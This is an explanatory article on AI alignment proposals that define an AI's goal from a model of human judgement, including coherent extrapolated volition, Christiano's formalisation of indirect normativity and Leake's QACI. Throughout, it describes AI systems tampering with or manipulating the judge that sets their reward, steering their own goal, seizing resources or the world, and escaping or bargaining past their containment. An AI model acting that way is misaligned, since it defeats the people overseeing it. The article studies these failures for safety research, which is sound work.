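# Errors in uploads and models of human preference when AI goals are built from them

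## Building an AI's goal from a model of human judgement

Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, define an AI's goal using a model of a person. The designers specify a human model rather than a list of what is good. A human model is a program or mathematical object meant to judge outcomes as a particular person, or people in general, would, and the AI's goal is to bring about whatever the model would rate highest. A fixed model is a human model that the designers settle before the AI acts on it and never revise afterwards.

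Models of human judgement range from simulated brains, which exist only in thought experiments, to the scoring networks that developers use to train chatbots. An AI whose goal is built from any of these models will also act on the model's mistakes.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. To optimise is to search the available actions for the one that leads to the highest number, or the highest average if the outcome is uncertain. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the number is called the reward. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something the designer cares about but cannot measure, as an exam mark stands in for knowledge. Proxies work tolerably until somebody optimises them hard. A pupil who works only for the mark, for example,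 may learn very little. A human model is a proxy for a person's judgement, which is itself an imperfect guide to what is good.

### Why designers do not simply write the goal down

Even small household jobs, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, are hard to specify as goals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used these examples. A programmer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that looks right will often reward behaviour nobody wanted. Such mistakes matter more in more powerful systems. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a utility function that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard had proposed a similar kind of training in 2001. He recalls in *Ethical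 Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that his first proposal was for AI to learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and to reinforce its behaviour accordingly.

People can often recognise a good result that they could not have specified. Almost anyone can pick the better of two attempted backflips, though few could write a formula for a backflip in terms of joints and velocities. Christiano and colleagues used this ability to train a simulated robot. A person watched pairs of clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one. A neural network learned to score the robot's behaviour in a way that predicted those choices, and the robot's controller learned to raise that score. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

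A second argument for the indirect route is that people change their minds for good reasons. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Any list of values fixed today, even a complete one, could look as bad to later generations. People who disagree about values may also find it easier to agree on a method, much as two physicists with different figures for the mass of the electron can agree on how to measure it.

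Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip study, applied this thinking to values as a whole in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. A utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible world, could probably describe his preferences, but he does not know U, and it is unlikely to have a simple specification. So he defines U(w) as how good he would judge the world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should then choose the action a with the highest expected value of U, written E[U(w) | do(a)]. It can estimate his verdict and act on the estimate without waiting for the reflection to take place.

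Christiano also considers asking for verdicts on actions instead of worlds. A person might have to think about something as large as a world for so long that he became quite different, whereas actions are more familiar. However, the reflection must then work out what each action would lead to. Christiano thinks this is manageable, since the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI it guides. That reply is weaker if the judge is a fixed model and the AI keeps improving.

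### Indirect normativity and coherent extrapolated volition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this strategy indirect normativity. It defines an AI's goal as whatever a specified process of human reflection would conclude, instead of listing what is good. Christiano (2012) borrowed the term in *A formalization of indirect normativity* and proposed what was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal of this kind that was not obviously terrible, though he did not think it was an adequate solution.

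Yudkowsky's older proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have the AI work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. The AI would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Where the extrapolation turned out too unpredictable or self-contradictory, the AI would leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down. Even sympathetic writers consider the scheme hard to implement. Arbital's account describes it as far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI, and Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, gave this difficulty as a reason to look for less ideal solutions that might be easier to build.

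### What the model can be made of

Neither proposal settles what kind of object should stand in for the person. The main candidates are these:

- An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a human model that engineers would make by scanning a brain and simulating its working parts. Bostrom also treats emulation as a separate route to safe AI, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 14*: start with a creature whose motives are acceptable and make it smarter. In that plan the upload is the AI. In the proposals considered here it is the judge that the AI consults.
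- A learned imitation is a network trained on records of what people did or wrote, so that it produces what they would probably do or write next.
- Inferred preferences are a utility function that an algorithm reconstructs from a person's choices, on some assumption about how choices reflect what the person wants.
- A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons or ratings to score an AI's outputs. The backflip experiment used one. Some developers now take the ratings from another AI system, a practice that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as an alternative to human feedback, and this puts a further step between the model and any actual person.

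Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences represent values poorly, because people construct them from reasons and values that a single number cannot capture. They would align an AI with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. If they are right, even a flawless model of somebody's preferences is the wrong target. The errors described below arise whatever the AI models, since any standard it applies by predicting human judgement depends on both the prediction and the judgement.

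### Tampering with the judge, and a judge who is mistaken

Suppose a widow leaves her house to her nephew and nothing to her niece because she believes the niece is rich. In fact, the niece has been bankrupt for years. A solicitor locks the will in a safe, and after the widow's death the executor follows it exactly. Nobody forged the will or pressured the widow, but the house still goes to someone she would not have chosen had she known the facts.

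Now suppose the nephew had stood over her while she wrote, or had switched the papers in the safe. The house might have gone to the same person, but a witness or a stronger lock could have prevented that, whereas a lock can't correct a false belief already in what she wrote.

In every proposal to build an AI's goal from a model of human judgement, the judgement can go wrong through outside influence, where the AI changes, deceives or replaces the model, or through the model's own error, where the model is mistaken even though the AI has left it alone.

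Hibbard illustrates outside influence with an AI that earns reward for work that helps a person, then operates on the person's brain so that the reward arrives whether or not it helps. His remedy is to have a model of the person explore a simulated future and give it a value between 0 and 1. Influence does not require surgery, however. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information that goes into it. Persuasion alone can also have the same effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harm in its own right because it subverts people's "epistemic integrity", roughly their capacity to form beliefs on good grounds, and its evaluation assesses that process separately from any bad outcome.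 The same separation applies here, because a judge can give a right or wrong answer whether or not they were manipulated.

An AI can influence the verdict it receives by choosing whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", and asks the mother because it would get more reward as a banker. The child has picked its own goal while appearing to learn it, without anyone lying or applying pressure.

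They call a process without this defect "uninfluenceable", meaning that facts the agent cannot alter determine the reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal it. For example, an instruction to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago is uninfluenceable. If the person will instead write it in an hour's time, the instruction loses this property, because the agent can get to the envelope first and write its own reward. Insulation means ensuring that nothing the AI does can change what the human model outputs, and using a fixed model is one attempt at it.

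The instructions in the sealed envelope, like those in the will, may be foolish, even if someone wrote them only an hour ago. Armstrong and colleagues say their analysis covers whether a learning process is bad, not whether the resulting reward function is flawed. A proof that an AI cannot influence its judge is therefore no evidence that the judge is right.

### Three kinds of error in the model

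A copying error is a difference between the human model's judgement and the judgement of the person it stands for. In the case of the will, a typist would have put the wrong nephew's name on the page by mistake. An upload from a scan that missed some connections between neurons might be more impatient than the original person and prefer quick gains she would have refused. Trained models can have copying errors too. The survey of human feedback notes that current methods often learn what correlates with people's feedback and miss what causes it. If raters prefer accurate answers, and the accurate answers they see happen to be long, a network may learn to reward length.

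A copied human error is a mistake that the real person would make and the model accurately reproduces. The widow's belief about her niece is an example. In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A perfect upload of Fred would also ask for box A.

Many such mistakes are systematic errors, which go in the same direction each time and so do not average out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several that psychologists have documented: people choose differently when the wording of a choice changes, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. If every rater makes the same systematic error, more labels only teach the network that error more exactly. Random mistakes are less serious because more labels can make up for them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random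 mistakes in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. On Atari video games, they found that human ratings often did only about as well as a set of error-free simulated ratings 40% smaller, a gap they thought might come partly from labelling mistakes.

An extrapolation error appears only in situations unlike those the model was built or tested in. The widow might have left "the contents of my desk" to a neighbour, thinking of pens and old letters, and then put a winning lottery ticket in the drawer.

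The backflip study contains a real case. Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they collected them only at the start. As the agent's play changed, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. It could not have tampered with the judge, because the feedback was complete before most of its training. Human foolishness was not the cause either, because the comparisons in these tests came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. The reward model had captured only part of what that program rewarded, and the omission mattered once the agent optimised the captured part.

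These categories overlap. The Pong network departed from its judge, so its fault was also a copying error, though it stayed hidden until play progressed. A perfect upload of a medieval farmer, asked to rule on organ transplants, might make the same mistake the farmer would, which would be a copied human error in an unfamiliar case. It is useful to name extrapolation errors separately because a model can pass every test on familiar cases and still contain them.

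### Why one remedy will not do

Copying errors are the easiest to fix, at least in principle. Someone can ask the person and the model the same questions, then use a finer scan or more data to correct any differences in their answers.

That comparison can't reveal an error the model has copied from the person, because the two agree. The judge needs better information or more time to think, which Yudkowsky's extrapolation is meant to supply. For example, a Fred who knew where the diamond was would ask for box B. But each improvement makes the model less like the person as he is now, and so harder to check by asking him. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". He advises people helping a friend not to extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because human guesses about what others would want are too unreliable. He holds that different precautions apply to an AI, which leaves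 open how anyone would verify a long extrapolation.

The natural remedy for extrapolation errors is to go back to the person whenever the AI reaches unfamiliar ground. Christiano and colleagues concluded from their Pong experiments that people should give feedback throughout learning, not only at the start. This is hard to reconcile with insulating the learning process from the agent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to push it towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. Preventing that requires working out a great deal rigorously before anyone has seen the situations in which the model will fail. They left open whether there is a compromise in which people could still revise the process but an agent could hardly steer it.

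## A simulated person asked to decide what is good

In April 2012 Christiano turned idealised reflection into a mathematical definition that designers could, in principle, write into an AI's code. The designers pick one person and describe her brain mathematically. They give the simulated person an imaginary computer of unlimited power, and she works on the question of what is good until she reaches an answer. The AI's goal comes from that answer.

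Christiano suggested that anyone facing a catastrophe might do well to concentrate on surviving it and leave as much of the philosophy as possible to someone with more time. One early critic thought this a strange detour, because the simulated person would face the same problem as the researchers, who might as well solve it themselves. But the simulated person would have no deadline, and so could spend longer on the problem than the researchers could.

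### H, T and U

The definition has three parts, which Christiano labelled H, T and U. Suppose the chosen person is Anna.

H is a mathematical description of Anna's brain. Nobody could write it out by hand, so researchers would record high-resolution data about her brain and define H as the simplest system that matches the recording. This summary of the method comes from *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

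T is a computer with unlimited memory and speed. H types in a program, as Anna would at a terminal, and T returns the output. No such machine could exist, but mathematicians often define idealised machines. Christiano said that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, would do, and so would a formal description of the programming language Python with endless memory. One reader worried that T might alter H's mind to make something easier to explain, but T has no aims of its own and only runs the programs H enters.

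U is the value that H finally outputs. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on Bostrom's book, describes this output as a utility function. Christiano's own version is odder, because the whole process takes no input and produces a single number. An AI can try to raise this number even though the definition already settles it, because H can use T to simulate the AI, see what it does to the world, and choose the number accordingly. For example, H outputs a low number if the AI drains a lake that people depend on, and a higher one if it leaves the lake alone. The AI does not know the number in advance, but it can work out which of its choices would go with a higher one.

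The cryptographer Wei Dai, who discussed the proposal with Christiano in 2012, compared this to a trade between the AI, which can act in our world but cares only about the number, and the simulated people, who set the number and care about our world but cannot act in it. Whether the AI could use this connection to steer H is a separate question from whether H would be right if left alone.

The AI could act on estimates of U without ever running H or T. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Anyone can define that number in a line. No computer will ever count it exactly, but mathematicians can estimate it, because the number of primes below a large x is roughly x divided by its natural logarithm. Christiano assumed that nobody could predict the exact result of a very long deliberation, but the AI could start with rough estimates on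 modest hardware.

Critics saw a danger in the period before the AI's estimates of U are good. Money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an AI that does not yet know what U favours might gather them at people's expense. It might even take them to calculate U more exactly. A more hopeful view is that an AI clever enough to see that U gave it a reason to take over the world could also see that it should do so without doing serious damage. On that view, the more likely failure is that the AI would realistically start with too little computing power to work out enough about U to do anything at all.

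Christiano did not think the definition was adequate, and wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with the values it lays out. He valued it for its precision, which lets critics state their objections concretely. Several of the objections apply even if nobody interferes with H.

### When the simplest match is not the person

The definition of H depends on an exact meaning for "simplest". The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data:

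K(x) = min { |p| : M(p) = x }

Here x is the data, p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and M is a standard computer that runs it.

Four months before the formalisation, Christiano (2011) pointed out in *Hazards for formal specifications* that the shortest program might describe the whole universe rather than just the person. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, a program could simulate all of it and then point to the place where the data about Anna appear. That program needs only the laws, the starting conditions and an address, because the details of Anna's brain arise as the simulation runs. A program that describes only her brain has to list the details of her particular connections. Picking out one location from 10^200 takes about 664 bits, far fewer than it takes to store this paragraph.

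Such a program would match the recording perfectly, but the researchers would learn nothing about Anna in particular from it. H must also respond to things Anna never saw, beginning with the first reply from T. A program that finds Anna's data inside a simulated universe contains no instructions for putting a different screen in front of her, so its response to T could be anything. A longer scan would not fix this extrapolation error, because the universe program would match the extra data too, with almost no added length, while the description of Anna's brain alone might have to grow.

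Christiano also described a stranger hazard, in which agents with far greater resources are simulating the person and can control what the experiment shows. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes a related argument about the Solomonoff (or universal) prior, a method of prediction that weights every possible program p by 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight. Many short programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent beings with their own aims. Those beings would have a reason to alter their universe's output wherever a predictor might read it.

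This argument is disputed. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the prior, so it is unclear how beings inside a program could search for the places where somebody uses it. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a partial move towards Christiano's view, away from an earlier belief that a good predictor ought to expect any interference that was really likely, in which case the interference would not count as an attack. The simpler hazard, where the shortest program describes a universe and not Anna, is enough to cause trouble for H and does not require anybody to have intentions.

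One remedy is to consider only programs that simulate something like a brain. The designers must then decide what a brain model should contain, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these are really ethical decisions. Its author, for example, is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry may be part of what grounds human sympathy. The author also thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, so the model might need a body and somewhere to walk. Even with a complete model, the designers must choose how long to run the simulation, and few people have useful intuitions about how that choice would affect a moral conclusion.

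### Whether one person is capable enough

Even a perfect simulation would not help if it copied the wrong person. A reader in 2012 remarked that a village fool would fail at the task, and asked how anyone could be confident that a reasonably intelligent adult would succeed.

Christiano's reply was mostly about the AI. People can reason about what the process would produce, so he hoped that an AI as clever as people could too, provided it roughly understood the definition's purpose. He added that this assumes the process works for the reasons people believe it does. The question about Anna remains open, because an AI that understood a fool's deliberations perfectly would still pursue the fool's conclusion. Unlimited computing power only partly makes up for a lack of ability. T could prove any provable theorem by trying every possible proof in turn, but H would first have to turn "what is good?"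 into something T could search for.

The choice of person matters for reasons other than intelligence. One reader asked what would happen if the AI simulated Hitler. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* expects any choice to be extremely controversial, and suggests simulating many brains, possibly everyone's, and looking for a consensus. The paper notes that this begins to resemble Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and prefers Yudkowsky's proposal as the more democratic of the two.

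Another reader asked how a model of a present-day brain could judge on behalf of people who may later alter their own minds. Christiano answered that H is only the starting point and can use T to simulate those altered minds too. The reader objected that nobody would run the simulations, so U would become more and more out of date. That is not quite right, because the definition of U includes the simulations whether or not anybody runs them. In practice, though, the AI would have to guess what such unfamiliar minds would conclude, and it might guess poorly.

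### What long isolation might do

A reader asked Christiano to imagine a kidnapper who locks a man in a box and tells him he will spend the rest of his life deciding whether it would be right to cure someone called Brad of cancer. After ten years, the prisoner might be resentful or mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. H, the simulated person, would be at the same risk, because an accurate model of a brain would react to confinement as the brain would.

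The obvious repairs have their own problems. Engineers cannot simply cut out the parts of a brain that produce boredom or resentment. Entertainment might distract H from the question or change her values. If the simulation were to stop as soon as she answered, she might think about little except her approaching death.

Christiano replied that H would be much better off than the prisoner. She would probably use her unlimited computer early on to make herself an extremely pleasant place to work. She could then create a community of colleagues by copying herself, emulating other people, or simulating worlds like Earth and reconstructing people from them.

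This addresses the worry that H would be lonely better than the worry that her values would change. She would begin alone and would have to create the other people, organise them into a productive society, and keep both their values and her own from drifting. One critic thought this far too hard for one person. Copies of herself would be the easiest colleagues to make, but they would share any systematic error she has, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. Simulated Earths would provide more varied company, but they would also contain wars, famines and torture, and a person decent enough for the job might refuse to create them.

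Someone with complete control over her surroundings might also get distracted by comfort. She might begin by creating an attractive companion, end up stimulating her own pleasure directly, and never answer the original question. The critic who raised this problem suggested running some basic checks on the process under ideal conditions. Researchers could learn something by watching volunteers for a few months, but no experiment with living people could show how someone would behave after centuries in control of her own world.

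Christiano himself pointed out another way H's values might change. Once she found that she had a computer of apparently infinite power, she would realise that her situation was hypothetical. He said that in her place he would change his views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter morally. Anna has never had reason to think that she might be hypothetical, so her present opinions are a poor guide to what H would conclude.

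### Early choices and an unfinished program

H has to arrange her world before she does much philosophy, and how she arranges it may affect her philosophy. The companions she creates first will influence whom she creates next, and a small difference in her first week could lead to a very different conclusion centuries later. One reader compared designing one's whole environment to taking an untested psychedelic drug, but allowed that the result might still be good enough.

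Christiano's defence was to let the reflection continue until it had adequately converged, meaning that further thought would no longer change the answer much. That answer could still be wrong. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* pictures the possible utility functions as a landscape of hills. If the right one shines like a beacon, a traveller on a lower hill will notice it and go on. Otherwise, the traveller may stay on the lower hill, satisfied. The essay considers the beacon possible but too uncertain to bet the future on, since a powerful AI that optimises a slightly wrong function may produce a very different world from one that optimises the right one.

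The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a deeper doubt in *On the limits of idealized values*. He considers the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value, and he finds problems of circularity and indeterminacy in it. He concludes that the view cannot supply a privileged and authoritative standard without certain strong empirical assumptions. For Christiano's definition, one such assumption would be that different reasonable ways of setting up Anna's reflection lead to much the same conclusions.

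Responding to Carlsmith's essay, Christiano defended idealisation as a useful rule of thumb when applied in small steps, with the person at each step endorsing the next. He granted that the simple form of the rule soon loses its value, once it has dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems and hard questions arise about which idealisation is best. He also noted that a person is not a single coherent thing, so different processes could balance her conflicting desires differently. Small steps reduce the risk of a sudden error, but a long series of them can still end somewhere Anna would have rejected at the start.

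A more ordinary mistake could stop the process altogether. Suppose H types in a program that never finishes. T never replies, H never receives her next input, and U never gets a value. One reader pointed out that when Python gets stuck on a real computer, the user can stop it and start again. Christiano answered that a real user does this because the program has taken too long. The definition could include a time limit too, and even a limit of a million years would prevent many accidents. But H would eventually need to run calculations of any length, and any fixed limit would cut some off. He concluded that the definition could reduce the danger but not eliminate it. T also could not simply reject the programs that never finish, because no program can tell in every case whether another program will finish, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

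Another participant proposed keeping the limit and adding a halting oracle, an imaginary device that H could use to find out whether a program will ever finish. A mathematical definition can refer to such a device even though nobody could build it. The oracle would make U harder for the AI to reason about, though the added difficulty might be small compared with that of the rest of the definition. H would still need the time limit as a fallback, because an oracle for ordinary programs can't always determine whether a program that itself uses the oracle will finish.

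### Whose interests the simulated person serves

Anna may be selfish, or may decide after long thought that selfishness is right. H would then also put "my own welfare" first, but would mean her own rather than that of the Anna in our world. H and her colleagues might therefore reward the AI for spending its resources on them and neglecting the biological people it was supposed to help. The reader who raised this problem added that coherent extrapolated volition shares it, because any such process would have difficulty keeping track of whose selfish wishes it is meant to serve.

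A more accurate copy would not solve the problem, because the better H reproduces Anna's concern for herself, the more strongly H will favour H. Designers could look for an unusually generous person, but even an impartial H might favour the simulation if it gives simulated and biological people equal weight and the simulated people greatly outnumber the rest.

### Borrowed predictions and the hashed brain

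Many of these failures would matter less if the AI could recognise and avoid obvious harms. Christiano argued that it could, since an AI that can follow any reasoning people can follow will know to avoid whatever people suspect U would condemn, such as torturing humans. People reach this conclusion about torture without calculating U because they know that H stands for a person and have a good idea of what a person would say.

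Wei Dai tested the argument by changing the definition without changing U. In his version, the designers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of Anna's brain data, which is a short string calculated from the data. Recovering the data from the hash is practically impossible. The definition of H then begins with an instruction to search through every possible set of data until one produces that hash. If the hash is long enough that only the right data matches, H and U stay the same. People who know where the hash came from can still conclude that U probably condemns torture, but the AI, which has only the formal definition, can't do so unless it can break the hash. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that the AI can carry out any reasoning people can.

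Christiano's formalisation already had a fallback for an AI that cannot do this reasoning itself. If the AI recognises that people are good at predicting other people, it can copy their reasoning or ask them. Wei Dai was not convinced. To copy human reasoning about people, the AI first needs a usable model of a person, and he doubted it could build one with its initial computing power, even from the unhashed brain data. It is also unclear what the AI would ask people, or how they would answer when they cannot formally define "torture".

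The hash example shows that a definition can be exact and correct yet give the AI that follows it almost no guidance. The AI could still learn about the hidden data in other ways. For example, a laboratory notebook might record that the hash came from Anna's scan, which would be good evidence for an AI that could read the notebook. To use it, the AI would have to treat an ordinary fact about the laboratory as evidence about a mathematical object. Christiano had doubts about a similar step, in which an AI draws mathematical conclusions from observing the world around it, though he expected a properly formulated decision theory to handle it.

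People expect U to condemn torture because they imagine H finishing her deliberation with her sanity and most of her values intact. If isolation has made her cruel, they are wrong, but their mistake protects everyone for a while because the AI avoids torture based on their prediction. That protection will weaken as the AI gets better at working out what H would really conclude, because it will rely less on what people told it and more on U itself.

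## Sealing the model off from the AI

Christiano's definition gives the simulated person a reason to simulate the AI in return, and a clever AI might exploit that. Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher who later founded the research group Orthogonal, proposed two schemes meant to keep the judge out of the AI's reach. She called the earlier one the insulated goal-program.

### A program the AI only has to run

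In this scheme, the designers build a very capable AI whose only goal is to run a particular program, and they separately write a program worth running. The program might contain a simulated world for people to live in, or a team of simulated researchers who have as long as they need to solve alignment.

When a model scores what an AI does, the AI has a reason to look for actions that the model scores too highly. An AI that only has to run a program has no such reason, because it succeeds whatever the program outputs. If the program calculates the digits of pi, the AI gains nothing by changing a digit. Leake added that the AI should also have no reason to run altered versions of the program for long, since they would use computing power without benefiting it.

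Sealing the model off from the AI lets designers use parts that they could not otherwise trust. Leake suggested that the program might judge simulated worlds with neural networks that are only vaguely friendly. However, a program that searches millions of worlds for the one its network scores highest is itself an optimiser, and it can end up exploiting the network's mistakes even without any influence from the AI outside.

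The simplest insulated program takes no input and runs the same way every time. Leake would prefer one that starts from a record of the world, as long as the record was made before the AI changed anything. To run its program for as long as possible, the AI would turn everything it could reach into computing hardware, including the Earth. Leake accepts this because she expects people, or at least their values, to survive inside the program. She also sees an advantage in it, since the AI would do whatever it took to keep its program running and so would prevent a rival company's AI from destroying the world six months later.

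That choice is itself a judgement about what is good, and the designers make it before the simulated researchers have begun to think. If the researchers concluded after a thousand years that the physical Earth had mattered for its own sake, it would be too late to act on that conclusion.

A commenter who had once favoured a similar plan doubted that anyone could build it, because the obvious program to use is an upload, and advanced AI will probably arrive before uploads do. The commenter added that nobody knew how to give an AI the goal of running a program. Another reader replied that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents, can already express such a goal, at least roughly. That still leaves the problem of building an AI that has the goal.

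### A real person on a particular day

Leake's later scheme, the question-answer counterfactual interval or QACI, avoids the need for an upload. It defines the AI's goal by what a real person would have written on one day in the past. Leake calls her example user Cindy, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. A computer generates a large file of random data, a gigabyte in one version, and shows it to Cindy. Leake calls this file the question, although it doesn't ask anything.
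2. Cindy thinks about the file for a day and then sends back a file of her own, the answer.
3. The AI, which has done nothing until now, starts work. Its goal depends on what Cindy would have answered if the first file had said something else, such as "what should the utility function be?", with spaces added to bring it up to a gigabyte.

Cindy's answer hardly matters. The two files identify one computer on one day, because a gigabyte of random data is so unlikely to occur twice by chance. A critic objected that a single exchange about random data would reveal very little about how a brain works. Leake replied that the AI only needs the files to identify Cindy, and can then ask her questions or scan her brain.

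If designers write an upload into the goal, any copying error in the upload becomes part of the goal, and the AI has no reason to fix it. In QACI, by contrast, the goal refers to Cindy herself. The AI still needs a model of her to guess what she would have said, but a copying error in that model is a mistaken belief about the goal, which the AI has reason to correct. Correcting the model doesn't remove Cindy's own mistakes, because an AI that predicts her perfectly will predict those too.

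A day is not long enough to write down everything that matters, so Leake lets Cindy's answer refer to further answers. A(q) stands for what Cindy would have answered if given the file q. Given the original question, Cindy might spend her day making notes and then return the expression A(notes). The Cindy who receives the notes adds to them and returns A(longer notes). This continues until one of these Cindys returns an actual utility function, and the AI's goal is to maximise that function.

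Each of these days begins on the same morning, and Cindy has nothing from the others except the file. One reader doubted that she would ever solve alignment this way. Another pointed out that a gigabyte holds about a billion letters, and Leake noted that the file could also contain software that each Cindy improves for the next. Leake also suggested extensions such as longer intervals, several people, or fifty chains of Cindys that work on a question separately before another chain compares their results.

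### What the AI can no longer do

Cindy's day is over by the time the AI has a goal, so the AI can't operate on the Cindy of that day, lie to her, threaten her or replace her. It could still drug or deceive the Cindy of today, but that wouldn't change what she would have answered then, and it would spoil one of the AI's best sources of evidence. Running a rigged simulation of her wouldn't help the AI either. The goal depends on what she would really have said, so a rigged simulation would only mislead the AI about its own goal.

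In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the AI's actions can reveal its goal but not influence it. This is an improvement over rewards that a living person gives day to day, because the most obvious ways for an AI to get an easier goal are to alter, deceive or replace that person.

All of this depends on the AI having the intended goal. Several readers thought this was the weakest point of the plan, because nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably pursues a goal written in mathematics. One added that by the time anyone does, there will probably be better options than asking a hypothetical Cindy. Leake acknowledged that the insulation might fail if the AI could affect Cindy through Cindy's thoughts about it.

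### Influence through prediction

Participants in the 2012 discussion of Christiano's definition worried that an AI could influence H, the simulated person, through her predictions of what it will do. If H works out that the AI will cooperate only when its goal is easy to achieve, she may give it an easy goal. Similarly, a shopkeeper who expects a customer to walk out unless he gets a discount may lower the price before the customer speaks.

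Vladimir Nesov answered that the AI does not control a simulation that takes nothing from it. He compared this to the problem of keeping a dangerous AI in a box when it may talk its keepers into releasing it. Here the people are in the box, and they must not let the AI in. The simulation should therefore take no input and produce its output blindly. The people inside should also avoid running a copy of the outside AI or any other dangerous AI.

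Christiano replied that once they were powerful enough, they would let the AI in so that they could control it. Nesov saw no need for this, because he thought they only had to tell the AI where to find its goal.

Wei Dai then asked what difference it made whether the simulated people wrote a utility function for the AI to maximise or calculated the function themselves and output the resulting number. To calculate it, they have to work out what the AI does, so the AI is already part of their calculation.

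Nesov answered that the AI has to control the value of its utility, or it would have no reason to act, but it must not control the researchers who define that utility. Similarly, a runner determines her own time in a race but should have no say in the length of the track. Dai thought Christiano would treat this restriction as a safety rule that the researchers might later relax. Once they knew how to do so safely, they might want to simulate part of the AI or predict how it would respond to different definitions.

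A drawback of Nesov's rule is that a judge who refuses to think about the AI must choose its goal without checking what the AI would do with it. The rule also depends on the judge following it. Leake's scheme only works if Cindy knows what it is for, so she will certainly have the AI in mind when she writes her answer. She writes it before the AI exists, so the AI can't bribe her or operate on her. But if she chooses to imagine an AI in detail, it could still outwit her, and she has only her own good sense to prevent that.

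*An argument against indirect normativity* warned of a related danger and deliberately left out the details, but much of the discussion beneath it was about blackmail. Yudkowsky thought that a distant agent could use threats to take over any AI that reasons in certain ways, and that nobody yet knew how to design an AI that was immune. One commenter was less worried about the simulated people, because they could refuse to bargain with anyone until they understood bargaining, and could notice any problem that people outside can notice now. The commenter thought it more likely that the AI outside would lose at bargaining and give up working out its goal, which the simulated people could not prevent, however wise they were.

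### Pointing at the wrong person or the wrong question

People know what "the file on Cindy's computer" means, but a mathematical definition has to specify it from scratch. Leake and Persson, who worked together at Orthogonal, wrote a formal definition that starts with all computable universes and narrows them down.

Their method uses pairs of short programs. Call the first f. It takes a complete description of the world at one moment, w, and separates it into the question file q and everything else, which they call τ (tau). The second, g, puts the pieces back together:

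f(w) = (q, τ) and g(q, τ) = w

To find the world in which Cindy received a different file q′, the definition keeps τ and swaps the file:

w′ = g(q′, τ)

It then searches the future of w′ for her answer. Many pairs of programs will fit the data, so the definition gives more weight to those that are simple, run quickly and change little else in the world. The AI's final goal is a weighted combination of all the candidates' results. A wrong candidate could therefore do harm by partly determining the goal, even if it doesn't replace Cindy completely.

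An attacker could deliberately create a wrong candidate by reproducing the same random data somewhere else and arranging for a different answer to follow it, much as hypothetical beings might interfere with the scan that defines H. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by preferring the match closest in time to the expected moment. They also attach a long signature to the answer to identify the right file. One critic thought that in a large enough universe somebody would be faking the scene for every possible string of data. Leake said she was not confident she had ruled that out.

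The swap can also go wrong without an attack. Suppose f finds the file in the computer's memory a minute after Cindy has opened it. In the altered world, the memory contains a question, but Cindy has already seen a screen of random characters and responds to those. A rule that favours small changes could even encourage this, because altering only the memory is a smaller change than also altering the screen and what Cindy saw.

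One commenter pressed Leake on whether "what she would have answered" had a definite meaning. Leake said the mathematics would always give it one, though perhaps not the one intended. That was the commenter's worry, and they suggested that the AI should stay uncertain about how to reason about such cases and be guided by how people would want it to reason. Leake thought accuracy ought to be enough. But if the definition picks out the wrong minute or the wrong woman, a more capable AI will only work out the wrong answer more accurately.

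### A million days in a row

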